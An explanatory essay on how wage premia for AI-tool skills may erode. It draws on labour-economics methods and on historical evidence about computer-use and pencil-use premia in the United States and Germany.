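# How quickly wage premia for AI-tool fluency are likely to erode

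## What a pay premium for a tool skill is, and what makes it shrink

A wage premium is the percentage by which workers with a certain skill out-earn comparable workers without it. Economists have estimated such premiums for university degrees, office computers and single pieces of software, and more recently for skill with artificial intelligence (AI). The AI estimates vary widely. The *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026), a study of job advertisements by the accounting and consulting firm PwC, puts the premium at 62 percent. *Pay and Beyond* (2025) puts it at almost 30 percent in the United States. In its strictest comparison, *New Skills, Higher Pay?* (Koll, Li and Tavares, 2026) finds a premium of 1.4 percent for advertisements that ask for skill in using AI tools.

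Part of the gap comes from what counts as an AI skill. PwC's group includes people who build AI systems as well as people with AI-tool fluency, meaning skill in using AI products at work. Most of the rest comes from who is compared with whom. For someone deciding whether to learn such a tool, both the size of the premium and how long it lasts matter. How long it lasts depends on what employers are paying extra for.

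### The wage regression

Economists usually estimate a premium with a regression, a statistical method for separating the influence of several factors on one outcome. In its simplest form the equation is

log wage = a + b × skill + controls

The equation uses the natural logarithm of the wage. "Skill" equals 1 for workers who have the skill and 0 for those who do not. The controls are other things that affect pay, such as schooling, experience, occupation, place and employer, and a is the log wage when Skill and all the controls are zero. The gap in log pay that remains between workers with and without the skill after adjusting for these controls is b.

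If two workers are alike in every control but only one has the skill, their log wages differ by b. The skilled worker's wage is therefore exp(b) times the other's, and the premium is exp(b) − 1. Giles (2018) derives this by writing the equation for the wage itself and setting the skill first to 0 and then to 1, so that everything else cancels. The conversion hardly matters for small values, since a b of 0.02 is a premium of 2.0 percent. But a b of 0.20 (also called 20 log points) is a premium of 22 percent, and a premium of 62 percent corresponds to a b of about 0.48.

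A pay premium is called adjusted if the estimate includes controls and raw if it doesn't. PwC's 62 percent is close to raw. Within each sector, PwC compared average advertised pay in advertisements asking for at least one AI skill with average advertised pay in all the others, and it notes that the estimate does not control for education, experience or location. An advertisement for a senior engineer in an expensive city therefore counts towards the AI premium if it mentions machine learning.

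Koll and colleagues, economists at the International Monetary Fund, found that the estimated pay premium for new skills shrinks as controls are added. They used 53 million American job advertisements from 2020 to 2024 and studied new skills of all kinds, meaning those almost absent from advertisements in 2010 and 2011. After controls for occupation, industry, county and year, advertisements that list a new skill offer 6.5 percent higher pay than others (b = 0.063). Adding a control for the employer lowers b to 0.042, because firms that pay well anyway are also more likely to ask for new skills. Among advertisements from the same firm in the same year, for the same occupation in the same industry and county, the premium is 2.4 percent (b = 0.023).

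The raw figure for the premium is probably too high, but the most heavily controlled one may be too low. If learning a tool gets a clerk into an analyst's job or a better-paying firm, comparing analysts only with analysts and colleagues only with colleagues leaves out that gain. Job advertisements also show only the wage an employer posts, and the person hired may agree to a different one.

### The premium and the return to learning

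A measured premium is the difference in pay between people who have a skill and people who don't. The return to learning is how much more a particular worker would earn by acquiring the skill, and it can be much smaller.

Suppose Ana earns $40 an hour and Ben earns $32, and neither uses a certain tool. Then Ana learns it. A year later, Ben earns $32.64 after a 2 percent raise that everyone got, and Ana earns $42, a 5 percent raise. Ana, the tool user, now earns 29 percent more than Ben, the non-user, but she already earned 25 percent more before she learned the tool. Her pay grew about 3 percentage points more than his, which is a better estimate of how much learning the tool raised her pay.

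The other 25 percent is selection, meaning that workers who already earn more, or firms that already pay more, tend to take up a tool first. There are signs of this with AI. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) used configuration files on the code-sharing site GitHub to study the use of AI agents, systems that carry out a task of many steps on their own once given a goal. It found that better-paid occupations adopt agents more. The link weakens after accounting for whether current AI tools can handle an occupation's tasks at all, and it reverses among the most educated occupations. The study compares occupations, so it only suggests how individual workers sort themselves.

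The standard remedy is to follow the same people over time and give each worker a separate starting level in the equation:

log wage of worker i in year t = a_i + b × skill_it + c_t + controls

The term a_i, called a worker fixed effect, accounts for anything lasting about a person that affects pay, such as talent, schooling or a good first job. The term c_t accounts for pay rises common to everyone in that year. The coefficient b then measures how much a worker's pay changes when that worker takes up or drops the tool, compared with the change for people whose use stayed the same. In the example, b is 0.029, or about 3 percent.

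Fixed effects do not remove all bias. If Ana learned the tool because her manager had already picked her for promotion, b still includes the promotion's effect on her pay. The estimate can also be too low, because some gains arrive only when a worker changes employer, perhaps years later, and a short study misses them. Fixed effects also make the estimate more sensitive to mistakes in recording who uses a tool, because it depends entirely on the few people whose recorded use changes.

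Job advertisements don't track individual workers, so studies that use them can't include worker fixed effects. The nearest substitute is to control for the employer. Another way to avoid selection is to run an experiment. *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (2026) had recruiters judge computer-generated CVs that systematically varied in whether and how they mentioned AI skills. Because the researchers chose which CVs listed the skills, well-paid people could not sort themselves into the AI group. However, the experiment measures the chance of an interview, not pay.

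Selection also affects how the raw premium changes over time. Early users of a tool may be mostly people like Ana. As people like Ben join them, users' average pay moves closer to everyone else's, and the raw premium falls even if learning the tool still adds the same 3 percent to anybody's pay. The trend in the raw premium is therefore weak evidence of whether a skill is keeping its value.

### Supply, demand and the size of the premium

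Suppose the selection is gone and a true premium remains. Its size depends on how scarce the skill is relative to what employers want. Katz and Murphy (1992), in *Changes in Relative Wages, 1963-1987*, used a relation for this that became standard in labour economics:

ln(w_s/w_u) = (1/σ)[D − ln(S/U)]

Here w_s is the wage of workers with the skill and w_u the wage of workers without it, so the left side is the premium in logs. S and U are the amounts of labour the two groups supply. D is relative demand, the log of the ratio of skilled to unskilled labour that employers would want if both cost the same. σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily employers can use one group in place of the other. If relative supply S/U rises by 1 percent and demand doesn't change, the relative wage falls by about 1/σ percent.

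If σ = 4, 10 percent of workers have some tool skill, and the premium is 20 log points, then S/U is 1/9, its log is −2.20, and D must be −1.40. This value of D means employers would want about 20 percent of workers to have the skill if it cost them nothing extra. Only 10 percent have it, and the premium reduces demand to match. The table starts from this case and raises the skilled share.

| Share of workers with the skill | Premium if demand stands still | Rise in D that would keep the premium at 20 log points |
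|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 log points (22%) | 0 |
| 12% | 15 log points (16%) | 0.20 |
| 14% | 10 log points (11%) | 0.38 |
| 16% | 7 log points (7%) | 0.54 |
| 18% | 3 log points (3%) | 0.68 |
| 20% | about zero | 0.81 |

Half of the premium is gone when 14 percent of workers have the skill, and all of it is gone at about 20 percent. If D has risen by 0.8 by then, the premium does not shrink. A rise of 0.8 in logs is large, because it means employers want 2.2 times as many skilled workers per unskilled worker as before at any given relative wage.

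The same relation gives the premium's yearly change, which is the growth of demand minus the growth of relative supply, all divided by σ. If σ is 4 and relative supply grows by 20 log points a year more than demand does, a premium of 20 log points shrinks by 5 log points a year. It falls to half its starting size in two years (its half-life) and to zero in four.

The value σ = 4 is an assumption. Katz and Murphy estimated about 1.41 for college-educated against high-school-educated labour, and used 4 only as a high case. A higher value seems reasonable for a tool, because a colleague who does not know the tool can often do the same job more slowly, while someone without a degree often cannot do an engineer's job. A lower σ makes the premium shrink faster as the skill spreads. With σ = 1.41 and the same starting point, the 20 log points disappear when the skilled share reaches 13 percent.

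The relation is a good guide to the direction in which a premium moves, but only a rough guide to the size of the change. It described the wages of US college graduates well for a long time. Katz and Murphy found that the supply of college-educated labour, relative to high-school labour, grew by about 4.5 percent a year from 1963 to 1987, while the college premium showed almost no overall trend, which implies that demand grew about as fast. When supply grew faster in the 1970s, the premium fell. Among workers with one to five years of experience, graduates earned 1.61 times as much as high-school leavers in 1969 and 1.44 times as much in 1979. Supply growth then slowed, and the ratio reached 1.82 by 1987. Katz and Murphy were wary of their elasticity estimate because it rests on 25 yearly observations. In *Beyond the Race between Education and Technology*, Katz (2025) adds that the model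 overpredicts the college premium of the 2020s, which has been flat since 2015.

### The floor set by the cost of learning

Taken literally, the relation gives a negative premium once more than 20 percent of workers have the skill. That should not happen, since a skilled worker can always take a job that does not need the skill. The fall should usually stop somewhat above zero, because learning costs time and money and people stop bothering when it no longer pays. Leaving interest aside, the lowest premium that still repays a learner is

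floor = cost of learning ÷ (yearly pay × years the skill lasts)

Suppose learning a tool costs $2,000, or about 52 hours of work at a salary of $80,000. If the skill is useful for one year, the premium has to be at least 2.5 percent to recover that cost. If it is useful for three years, about 0.8 percent is enough. If the tool changes so much that the skill is worthless after six months, the premium has to be at least 5 percent.

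A skill that goes out of date quickly needs a higher premium to attract learners. A steady premium on such a skill is mostly compensation for relearning it, and the worker who receives it may be no better off than a colleague who never learned it. This assumes that workers pay for the learning themselves. When an employer teaches the tool during paid hours, workers need almost no premium to learn it. When many people cannot learn the skill without unreasonable effort or expense, the premium can stay well above the minimum needed to attract learners.

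Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of the job site Indeed, found a pattern that fits this reasoning in more than 6 million job advertisements from six countries in Asia and the Pacific. Compared with jobs that require no digital skills, jobs that require basic ones pay 3.6 percent more, those that require intermediate ones pay 11 percent more, and those that require advanced ones pay 26 percent more. Harder skills take more time and money to learn, and they pay more. But jobs that need advanced digital skills differ from other jobs in many ways, so the difficulty of learning the skills is unlikely to explain the whole difference in pay.

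### Four ways a premium shrinks

The simplest way a premium shrinks is that more people learn the skill. Relative supply rises and the premium falls towards its floor, as in the table above. According to Katz, the rapid spread of high-school education in the United States from about 1910 helped reduce the pay advantage of high-school graduates and white-collar workers between 1910 and 1960. That took half a century because the country had to build schools and wait for pupils to grow up. A tool that people can learn in 52 hours doesn't face that delay.

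A premium also shrinks when the tool gets easier to use. Beginners then get nearly the same results as practised users, so employers have less reason to pay for practice. Learning the tool also takes less time and money, so a smaller premium is enough to make it worthwhile. PwC reports a similar pattern for whole jobs. Since 2021, wage growth has been 42 percent higher in jobs where AI does the basic work and leaves the expert tasks to people than in jobs where AI takes over the complex work. This comparison across occupations does not isolate the effect of AI on any one worker's pay.

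When a tool is replaced, demand for the skill (D) drops, and the premium can disappear quickly even though nobody new has learned it. Economists call this skill obsolescence. The learning-cost floor gives no protection, because it only affects whether new people start learning. People who already have the skill lose what they put into learning it. But if workers abandon an old tool faster than firms do, the few who remain can be scarce and well paid for a while.

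Finally, the skill can become a condition of being hired. Employers may want it more than ever, but they expect it of everyone and pay nothing extra. Rony (2026), in *LLM Meets Job Advertisements*, found a pattern of this sort in British advertisements from 2016 to 2022. Interpersonal skills appear in about 90 percent of them and carry no significant premium. Computer and communications skills appear in about 55 percent and carry a premium of about 7 percent. AI skills appear in about 3 percent and carry a premium of about 9 percent, measured only among advertisements that also ask for computer skills. Because the study compares different skills over one period, it cannot show that any single skill lost its premium as it spread. More direct evidence, though only from a survey, comes from EconoTimes' *Payscale Survey Finds 55% of Organizations Made No AI Pay Changes* (2026). Respondents said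 that 61 percent of their organisations had added AI skills to existing roles, and 55 percent had made no pay adjustment for them.

A wage regression measures the premium poorly once a skill becomes standard in an occupation. If every worker has the skill, there is nobody to compare them with, and the premium cannot be estimated. If employers take the skill for granted and stop mentioning it, advertisements with and without the word describe the same job, and the estimated premium falls to zero. In both cases, workers without the skill are still at a disadvantage, but they now fail to get the job instead of earning less. They may therefore gain more from learning the skill than they would have when the premium was highest.

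### Where the premium ends up

There are three outcomes to look for with any past tool skill. The premium may persist, but only if demand keeps pace with supply or something keeps people from learning the skill. It may decay to the floor or to nothing. Or the extra pay may move to complementary skills, which become more valuable when the tool is available, such as judging whether its output is right.

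*Practice Makes Perfect* (2026) found an early example of such a move in occupations with high AI exposure, where AI can do a large share of the tasks. After the release of ChatGPT, the pay advantage from schooling fell in those occupations, while the advantage from experience rose for people early in their careers and fell for older workers. The paper's explanation is that AI makes textbook knowledge easy to get, so the judgment people acquire through practice is worth more. It covers a short window and does not try to forecast long-run returns, since schools, training and entry-level jobs will all adjust.

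Wage data can appear to show a lasting premium for a tool skill when the premium has moved to a complementary skill. Suppose a tool has become so easy to use that skill with it is worth nothing, while good judgment about its output is worth a great deal, and the people with good judgment also use the tool most. Because wage data rarely record judgment, a regression of wages on tool use would still show a sizable premium for the tool, and a worker who learned the tool because of that estimate would get almost none of it. To separate the value of the tool skill from the value of judgment, researchers need either a direct measure of judgment to use as a control, or data on the same workers before and after they took up the tool.

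## Computer use in the United States, 1984–2003

The wage premium for using an office computer has the longest record of any tool premium. Interviewers for the Current Population Survey, the main household survey of American employment, asked workers six times between 1984 and 2003 whether they used a computer at work, and recorded the earnings of about a quarter of them. Computer use more than doubled over the period, but the premium was about the same at the end as at the start.

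### Krueger's estimate

The Princeton economist Alan Krueger made the first systematic estimate of the premium in *How Computers Have Changed the Wage Structure* (1991), using the October 1984 and October 1989 rounds, with about 13,000 wage earners in each. The question covered "direct or hands on use" of any computer with a keyboard, from a mainframe terminal to a PC, for any task, from word processing to programming. The share of workers who said yes rose from 24.6 percent to 37.4 percent in those five years.

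The raw wage premium was 32 percent in 1984 and 38 percent in 1989. Controlling for schooling, experience, race, sex, marital and veteran status, union membership, part-time work and location reduced it to 18.5 percent in 1984 and 20.6 percent in 1989. Adding controls for 44 occupations and 48 industries reduced it further, to 9.0 and 11.4 percent. Krueger doubted that the estimates should control for occupation, since computer skills may lead to better-paid occupations. Krueger (1993), the journal version of the paper, gives 10 to 15 percent as the likely range.

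Krueger had no data that followed the same workers over time, so he tested for selection in other ways, including by comparing people who used a computer only at home with people who used one only at work. If the premium came from the traits of people who take to computers, both groups should have earned about the same premium. In 1989, the home users earned 7 log points more than people who used no computer at all, and the work users earned 18 log points more.

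Krueger also compared secretaries who used computers with those who did not. Between the two surveys, the share using a computer rose from 46 to 77 percent, and the wage premium rose from 6 to 9 percent. In a telephone survey answered by 83 temporary employment agencies, the typical secretary with computer skills earned $12.77 an hour, 40 percent more than the $9.14 earned by an otherwise identical secretary without them. That gap was far larger than the one in the household survey.

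A separate survey of young people who went to work straight from high school included their test scores, grades and parents' education. The premium was about 11 log points with or without these controls. However, workers with higher test scores earned slightly less in this sample, and most had been working for only a few years. The scores therefore can't have captured much of the ability that employers paid for, so controlling for them is a weak test of whether computer users would have earned more anyway. Krueger also compared birth cohorts whose computer use had grown at different speeds. This gave a premium of about 29 log points, but the model failed a standard validity test and the estimate was very sensitive to small changes in the controls.

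Krueger's larger claim was that computer use explained part of the rising return to education. An extra year of schooling was associated with 7.6 percent higher pay in 1984 and 8.6 percent in 1989. Over the same years, the gap in computer use between college and high-school graduates widened from 22 to 29 percentage points. With computer use held constant, the return to a year of schooling rose only from 6.9 to 7.5 percent, so computer use accounted for 37 percent of the increase. When Krueger let the computer premium vary with schooling, computer use accounted for about half. If the computer premium partly reflects ability rather than payment for computer use, these shares do too.

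Krueger expected the premium to fall. More than half of American students were already getting computer training at school, and he doubted that demand would keep growing as fast as it had in the 1980s.

### Two decades of the premium

Robert Valletta, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, repeated the estimate on all six rounds with nearly the same controls. *Computer Use and the U.S. Wage Distribution, 1984-2003* (Valletta 2006) reports the premium in logs, and the last column of the table converts it to percent.

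| Year | Workers using a computer at work | Adjusted premium, log points | Adjusted premium, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 25.0% | 16.4 | 18 |
| 1989 | 37.3% | 19.2 | 21 |
| 1993 | 46.5% | 21.7 | 24 |
| 1997 | 50.6% | 18.4 | 20 |
| 2001 | 54.8% | 17.5 | 19 |
| 2003 | 56.5% | 16.1 | 17 |

The margin of error on each estimate is under 2 log points either way, so the rise to 1993 and the fall afterwards are too large to be sampling noise. Controlling for occupation lowers the whole series but leaves the pattern over time much the same. Between 1993 and 2003 the premium fell by about a quarter, measured in logs. At that rate it would halve about every 23 years, though more than half of the drop came by 1997.

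More educated workers were much more likely to use a computer. In 2003, 82.5 percent of workers with a bachelor's degree did, compared with 41 percent of those with only a high-school diploma and 16 percent of those without one. Up to 1997, the wage premium for computer use varied little with education. Krueger had found that it rose with schooling, but Valletta attributed this to the way Krueger measured schooling, in years. When education was divided into levels, the premium in the 1980s was similar across levels or somewhat lower for the most educated.

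After 1997, the computer-use premium grew larger for college graduates than for other workers. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco (2004) estimated it at 31.4 percent for graduates in 2001, compared with 19.2 percent for all workers. Valletta suspected that the 2001 survey exaggerated the jump, because the general pay gap between college and high-school graduates was unusually wide in that sample. In 2003 the premium was about 24 percent for workers with a bachelor's degree and about 14 percent for workers who had not finished high school. The graduates' larger premium appeared only among men, and in 2003 most of the difference disappeared with controls for broad occupation.

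These figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that a tool premium disappears once most people use the tool. There was one computer user for every three non-users in 1984, and 1.3 users for every non-user in 2003. Under the supply-and-demand relation from the previous section, with the same assumed elasticity of substitution of 4, the premium would have reached zero around 1990, when about 39 percent of workers used a computer, if demand had not changed. Instead, it was close to its peak. For the premium to be at its 2003 level, employers must have wanted nearly four times as many users per non-user as in 1984, at any given relative wage. The premium for graduates is even harder to reconcile with the idea, because it rose when four in five of them already used a computer.

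### Why wide use did not remove the premium

Demand may have kept up with supply. Computers became cheaper and more useful throughout the period, and Autor, Katz and Krueger (1997), in *Computing Inequality*, found that the industries that adopted them most heavily also raised the skill level of their workforces fastest. They estimate that the spread of computers may explain 30 to 50 percent of the faster growth in demand for more-skilled workers since 1970. According to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of that work, *How Has Computer Use Changed the Labor Market?*, the industries where computer use grew most shifted towards managers and professionals and away from clerical and service workers. Beaudry, Doms and Lewis (2006), in *Endogenous Skill Bias in Technology Adoption*, found that the pay advantage of skilled workers rose most in the American cities where firms adopted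 PCs most intensively.

This evidence is about the demand for educated workers, and it would look the same if employers paid for education and judgment but not for the ability to operate a computer. The premium series can't settle the question either, because demand isn't observed directly. Each new survey adds one premium and one unknown level of demand, so some path of demand will always fit. With an elasticity of 4, that path has demand growing by about 13 log points a year up to 1993 and by about 2 a year afterwards. This would agree with Krueger's forecast of a slowdown, but the path is calculated from the premia, so it isn't independent evidence for the forecast.

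Krueger took the slight rise in the premium as a sign that selection was not its main cause, since less able new users should have pulled it down. But people who take up computers also leave the group of non-users, which lowers that group's average pay too.

Suppose eight workers earn $10, $11, $12 and so on up to $17 an hour, and computers go to the best-paid first without raising anyone's pay. When two workers have computers, users average $16.50 and non-users $12.50, a raw premium of 32 percent. When four have them, the averages are $15.50 and $11.50, and the premium is 35 percent. In this example the gap stays at $4 until everyone has a computer, even though computers don't raise anyone's pay.

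Valletta's regressions control for schooling, so the example applies only to differences that the survey did not record, which could still be large. In 2001 fewer than one graduate in five worked without a computer, and those who did probably held jobs unusual for graduates. Comparing other graduates with them could produce a high premium for graduates even if the computer added little. This would also help explain why the graduates' advantage shrank when Valletta controlled for occupation. He did not test this directly and says that his results do not account for unobserved traits. Selection is probably not the whole explanation, because Krueger found that the premium tended to be smaller in occupations where more people used computers, as would be expected if it depended on scarcity.

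Falling prices could have widened computer use without making the skill less scarce. Krueger cites an estimate that the price of a microcomputer of constant quality fell by 28 percent a year between 1982 and 1988. An expensive computer is worth buying only for a worker whose output will rise a great deal, but as the price falls, it becomes worth buying for workers who gain less. The share of people using computers therefore partly reflects what employers bought, and many of the new users may have been able to use a computer years before they got one. In that case, the supply of the skill grew more slowly than the table suggests.

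In *The Diffusion of Computers and the Distribution of Wages*, Borghans and ter Weel (2001) give a reason for pay to rise some time after workers start using computers. In their model, workers adopt a computer when its cost equals what it adds to their output, so they gain nothing at first and gain more as the cost falls. Early users could therefore have been gaining while new users gained little, which would keep the average gain up.

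Valletta expected falling prices to reduce the premium eventually, because cheaper equipment needs a smaller gain in output to pay for itself. The premium's decline after 1993 fits this. In the 1980s, though, the premium rose even as the price of a given amount of computing power fell 28 percent a year, or about 86 percent over six years. Firms bought more powerful machines over time, so their spending per worker fell by less, but the cost of equipment still can't explain much of the premium's size.

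### Handel's objection

The remaining possibility is that much of the premium was never payment for computer skill. *Computers and the Wage Structure*, by the sociologist Michael Handel, points out that Krueger's estimated return to computer use is more than twice the return to a year of schooling. If the premium compensates workers for learning to use computers, the average user must have needed training equivalent to about two years of school. Handel thought most people could learn what they needed in a matter of weeks. If a few weeks of training paid that well, many students in the 1980s would have left college for short computer courses, and there is no evidence that they did.

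The persistence of the premium strengthens this objection. Four weeks of unpaid full-time training costs about 8 percent of a year's pay, and a worker who then uses the skill for five years recovers that with a premium of about 1.5 percent. After 19 years the premium was still more than ten times that size, which suggests that something other than a few weeks of training separated users from non-users. Krueger's survey of employment agencies also supports the objection. About 62 percent of them trained people before placing them, and nearly all of those paid for the training, although the worker was free to leave afterwards. Krueger took this as a sign that the skill was valuable, but it also suggests that the skill was cheap to teach.

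Handel's main evidence comes from a January 1991 supplement to the same household survey, which covered eight tasks: using a computer, doing mathematics, writing, and reading materials such as letters, forms and manuals. He entered each task separately in a standard wage regression. Workers who did any one of them every day earned roughly 21 percent more than workers who never did it. Those who read or used letters every day earned 30 percent more, a larger premium than the one for computers. Handel was following up German research that had found similar premiums for using pencils and calculators.

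With all eight tasks in the same regression, the premium for computer use fell from about 21.5 log points to 12.7. Controls for detailed occupation, industry, time with the employer and supervisory training brought it to 7.3, and further questions about skills and training brought it to 6.6, or about 7 percent. Handel acknowledges that these controls may remove part of the effect of computer use itself, for instance if someone reads manuals because they use a computer.

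He also looked for signs that employers paid for computer skill itself. About 21 percent of respondents said their computer skills were not good enough for their job, yet they earned no less than comparable workers who were satisfied with theirs. Workers who had received computer training since being hired earned no more. Neither result is conclusive, since a fifth of the sample did not answer these questions and the people who got training may have been catching up with colleagues. In Krueger's 1989 data, e-mail carried the highest extra premium, about 15 log points, while programming carried none, even though e-mail was easier to learn. Krueger's explanation was that senior executives used e-mail a lot.

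Handel suggests that ordinary computer skill should have been getting less scarce all along, because producers lose customers when software is hard to use and so have an incentive to make it easier. Icons and menus, for example, replaced typed commands. He notes that programs also gained features, which had the opposite effect.

### What lasted

The series shows that a pay gap between users and non-users of a tool can last for at least 19 years, even after more than half of all workers use it. None of these estimates follows the same people from one survey to the next, so they don't show whether a worker who learned to use a computer in 1984 was still earning 18 percent more because of it in 2003. The series also starts when a quarter of workers already used computers, so a larger premium for the earliest users could have appeared and eroded before 1984.

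The skill itself also changed. The wording of the question barely changed, but using a computer at work meant something different in 1984, three years after the first IBM PC, than in 2003, when it often meant e-mail and the web. Someone who knew one word processor in 1984 and learned nothing afterwards would have had a skill of little value by 2003, yet the premium for "computer use" would not have reflected that loss. The premium on a broad category can stay steady while particular skills within it lose their value and workers learn new ones.

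Measuring how much an individual gained from starting to use a computer requires studies that follow the same workers over time. In one such study, *Which Workers Gain from Computer Use?*, Zoghi and Pabilonia (2004) found a wage gain of 3.8 percent for the average Canadian worker, about a fifth of the American premium.

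## Computers and pencils in Germany

The German research that Handel followed up tested Krueger's method. If regressing wages on computer use measures what employers pay for computer skill, the same regression for a tool anybody can use should give a premium of about zero. DiNardo and Pischke (1996), in *The Returns to Computer Use Revisited*, ran it for pencil use and found a premium of 12 to 14 percent.

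### Three surveys and a list of tools

Their data came from the Qualification and Career Survey, which two German research institutes ran in West Germany in 1979, 1985/86 and 1991/92. Each round covered just under 30,000 employed people aged 16 to 65. Besides pay, schooling and occupation, the survey recorded which tools people used at work, from computers to hammers. The share using a computer rose from 8.5 percent in 1979 to 35.3 percent in 1991/92.

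The German computer premium was similar to the American one. With controls for schooling, experience, sex, marriage, part-time work, city residence and civil-service status, it was about 12 percent in 1979, 17 percent in 1985/86 and 19 percent in 1991/92 (11.2, 15.7 and 17.1 log points). The figures for 1985/86 and 1991/92 are slightly below Krueger's for the United States in 1984 and 1989. Germany had more centralised pay setting and narrower pay gaps, so the similarity suggests that the premium had the same cause in both countries.

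DiNardo and Pischke ran the same regression for each of the other tools. The table gives the premia in log points. The last column compares only people in the same narrowly defined occupation.

| Tool | 1979 | 1985/86 | 1991/92 | 1991/92, within occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | 11.2 | 15.7 | 17.1 | 8.3 |
| Telephone | 13.1 | 11.5 | 13.6 | 7.2 |
| Pen or pencil | 12.2 | 11.2 | 12.7 | 5.0 |
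| Calculator | 8.8 | 12.8 | 12.9 | 5.4 |
| Working while sitting | 10.5 | 10.2 | no data | no data |
| Hand tools such as hammers | −11.7 | −8.7 | −9.2 | no estimate |

In 1979 pencils and telephones both carried a larger premium than computers. A telephone or a calculator may make someone more productive, but people who sit at work also earned about 10 percent more, and employers don't pay extra for the ability to sit. The tools in the upper rows are used in offices, and office jobs usually pay more than other jobs. The penalty of about 10 percent for hand tools fits this explanation, because people who use hammers and screwdrivers mostly do manual work.

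Controlling for occupation, using 501 to 1,073 categories, removed much but not all of each premium. For most office tools, 30 to 50 percent of the original premium remained, but the 1979 computer premium fell from 11.2 to 2.5 log points. Pencil users still earned about 5 percent more than non-users in the same occupation, so even very detailed occupation controls leave some of the difference between better and worse jobs in the estimate.

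The 1979 survey recorded school grades in mathematics and German and the father's occupation. Adding these as controls for ability hardly changed the pencil premium. Krueger had found a similar result for computers reassuring, but the pencil result suggests that a premium's surviving such controls is poor evidence that employers are paying for the tool.

DiNardo and Pischke imagine a researcher who wants to estimate the computer premium but whose assistant pulls the pencil variable by mistake. They doubt the researcher could spot the error from the wage regressions alone.

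Computer skill may still have been worth something. A large premium can arise without any payment for the tool, but we can't tell from this how much of the computer premium arose that way. The computer premium also grew by about half between 1979 and 1991/92, while the pencil premium hardly moved. DiNardo and Pischke attribute the growth to who got the new computers. Over those years, computer use rose from 17 to 68 percent among college graduates but only from 3 to 10 percent among the least educated. The estimates already control for schooling, so this explains the growth only if, among people with equal schooling, computers also went to those in better-paid jobs.

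### Knowing a tool and using it

A second test relies on how a labour market should pay for a scarce skill. Suppose few people can operate a computer and firms with computers pay extra for those who can. Other employers would have to match that pay to keep workers who have the skill, so everyone who has it should earn the premium, whether or not they use it in their current job. Once a regression controls for knowing how to use a computer, using one at work should add nothing to the predicted wage.

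DiNardo and Pischke could check this with the 1979 survey, which covered skills as well as tools. About 16 percent of workers said they had computer skills, and nearly two thirds of them did not use a computer at work. In a regression that included both skills and use, the premium was 12.4 log points for computer skills and 4.1 for computer use. Controlling for occupation reduced these premiums to 5.6 and 0.2 log points.

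About one worker in ten had computer skills but used no computer at work, and these workers still earned a 13 percent premium. This does not show that employers pay for computer skill, because a firm without computers gains nothing from it. Such a firm will pay 13 percent more only if the person is worth that much more in a job without computers. People who had learned about computers by 1979 must therefore have had something else to offer. DiNardo and Pischke suggest that they may have been more enterprising during their education. If some other quality explains their pay, it may also explain the pay of people who did use computers.

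The pencil premium was also still 10.6 log points after controlling for computer knowledge, and 5.3 after controlling for occupation as well, so pencil use was not a proxy for computer knowledge.

The distinction matters to someone deciding whether to learn a tool. A premium on knowledge would reward a course taken at home, but a premium on use might go only to people whose employer gives them the tool, so learning it privately would not help until they changed jobs. The German figures fit a premium on knowledge better, but that premium could reflect selection just as easily as the premium on use, because workers were not randomly assigned to computer courses.

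### Where the American data disagree

DiNardo and Pischke also went back to the American survey of young high-school graduates that Krueger had used, and there the calculator premium was much smaller than the computer premium. It was between 2.1 and 2.4 log points, about a fifth of the computer's 11 and no more than a quarter of the German calculator premium. The pattern for knowledge and use was also reversed. People who had ever used a software package or written a program earned no more than others, while people who used a computer on the job earned the full premium.

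These findings are evidence against the claim that any office tool would give the same result. But they come from an unusual group, and many of these young workers may not yet have found jobs that rewarded what they knew. DiNardo and Pischke cite Hamilton and Yuen, who used wages from two years later, included people who had attended college, and found a premium of about 8 percent for computer knowledge. Handel's results for American workers of all ages are closer to the German ones.

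The same survey bears on Krueger's comparison of people who use computers at home with those who use them at work. Better-paid people could more easily afford a home computer, so having one may be a poor sign of ability. DiNardo and Pischke showed how large this income effect could be using video recorders, which were fairly expensive in the mid-1980s and need little skill. People who used one at home earned 4 to 5 log points more than people who did not.

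DiNardo and Pischke then turned to Krueger's comparison of occupations over time. Between 1984 and 1989, wages had grown faster in occupations where computer use grew faster, which implied a premium of about 10 log points. Following a suggestion by Autor, Katz and Krueger, they controlled for the average schooling of each occupation in 1984. The estimated premium changed to −4.8 log points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Pay had risen fastest in occupations that employed educated people, and growth in computer use did not help explain the increases.

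### Spitz-Oener's reply

The pencil result made many economists give up on estimating the computer premium. Spitz-Oener's *The Returns to Pencil Use Revisited* (2007) reopened the question with the next round of the German survey, from 1998/99, when 57 percent of workers used a computer. She repeated the regression that includes all the tools at once, which shows what each tool's users earn beyond what the other tools predict. The premia are again in log points.

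| Tool | 1979 | 1985/86 | 1991/92 | 1998/99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | 6.7 | 10.5 | 12.6 | 14.6 |
| Telephone | 7.2 | 4.4 | 4.5 | −1.9 |
| Pen or pencil | 6.1 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 0.3 |
| Calculator | 1.7 | 5.4 | 4.4 | 5.1 |
| Working while sitting | 5.8 | 5.1 | no data | 6.5 |

The wage premium for using pencils at work had disappeared, while the premium for using computers was higher than ever. When Spitz-Oener studied pencils on their own, controlling for personal characteristics and the kind of work people did removed the premium. The computer premium remained after a much longer list of controls, including the employer's size, industry and performance, and was still 7.6 log points, or about 8 percent, after she also controlled for 77 occupations. The journal version, *Returns to pencil use revisited* (Spitz-Oener, 2008), gives a range of 8 to 15 percent.

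Her explanation, which she calls speculative, is that computers changed what their users did at work. She sorted the activities listed in the survey into five kinds of task. Analytic tasks include research, planning and design. Interactive tasks include negotiating, teaching, selling and managing staff. Routine cognitive tasks include bookkeeping and correcting texts. The other two kinds are routine manual work, such as operating machines, and non-routine manual work, such as repairs. A computer can take over work that follows fixed rules, which leaves people more time for analysis and for dealing with others.

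The changes within occupations between 1979 and 1998/99 fit this account. Occupations where computer use grew faster moved further towards analytic and interactive tasks and away from routine ones, while those where pencil use grew faster moved towards routine cognitive tasks and away from interactive ones. In 1998/99, a worker who did all the listed analytic activities earned 12 log points more than a similar worker who did none. The gap was about 16 log points for interactive activities and close to zero for routine cognitive ones.

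Tasks explain only part of the computer premium, though. Among the same group of about 8,900 workers, controlling for tasks lowered the premium from 21.6 to 17.1 log points, and adding controls for employer and region lowered it to 12.2. Some of the remaining premium could be payment for computer skill, and some could come from differences between jobs that a list of activities does not record.

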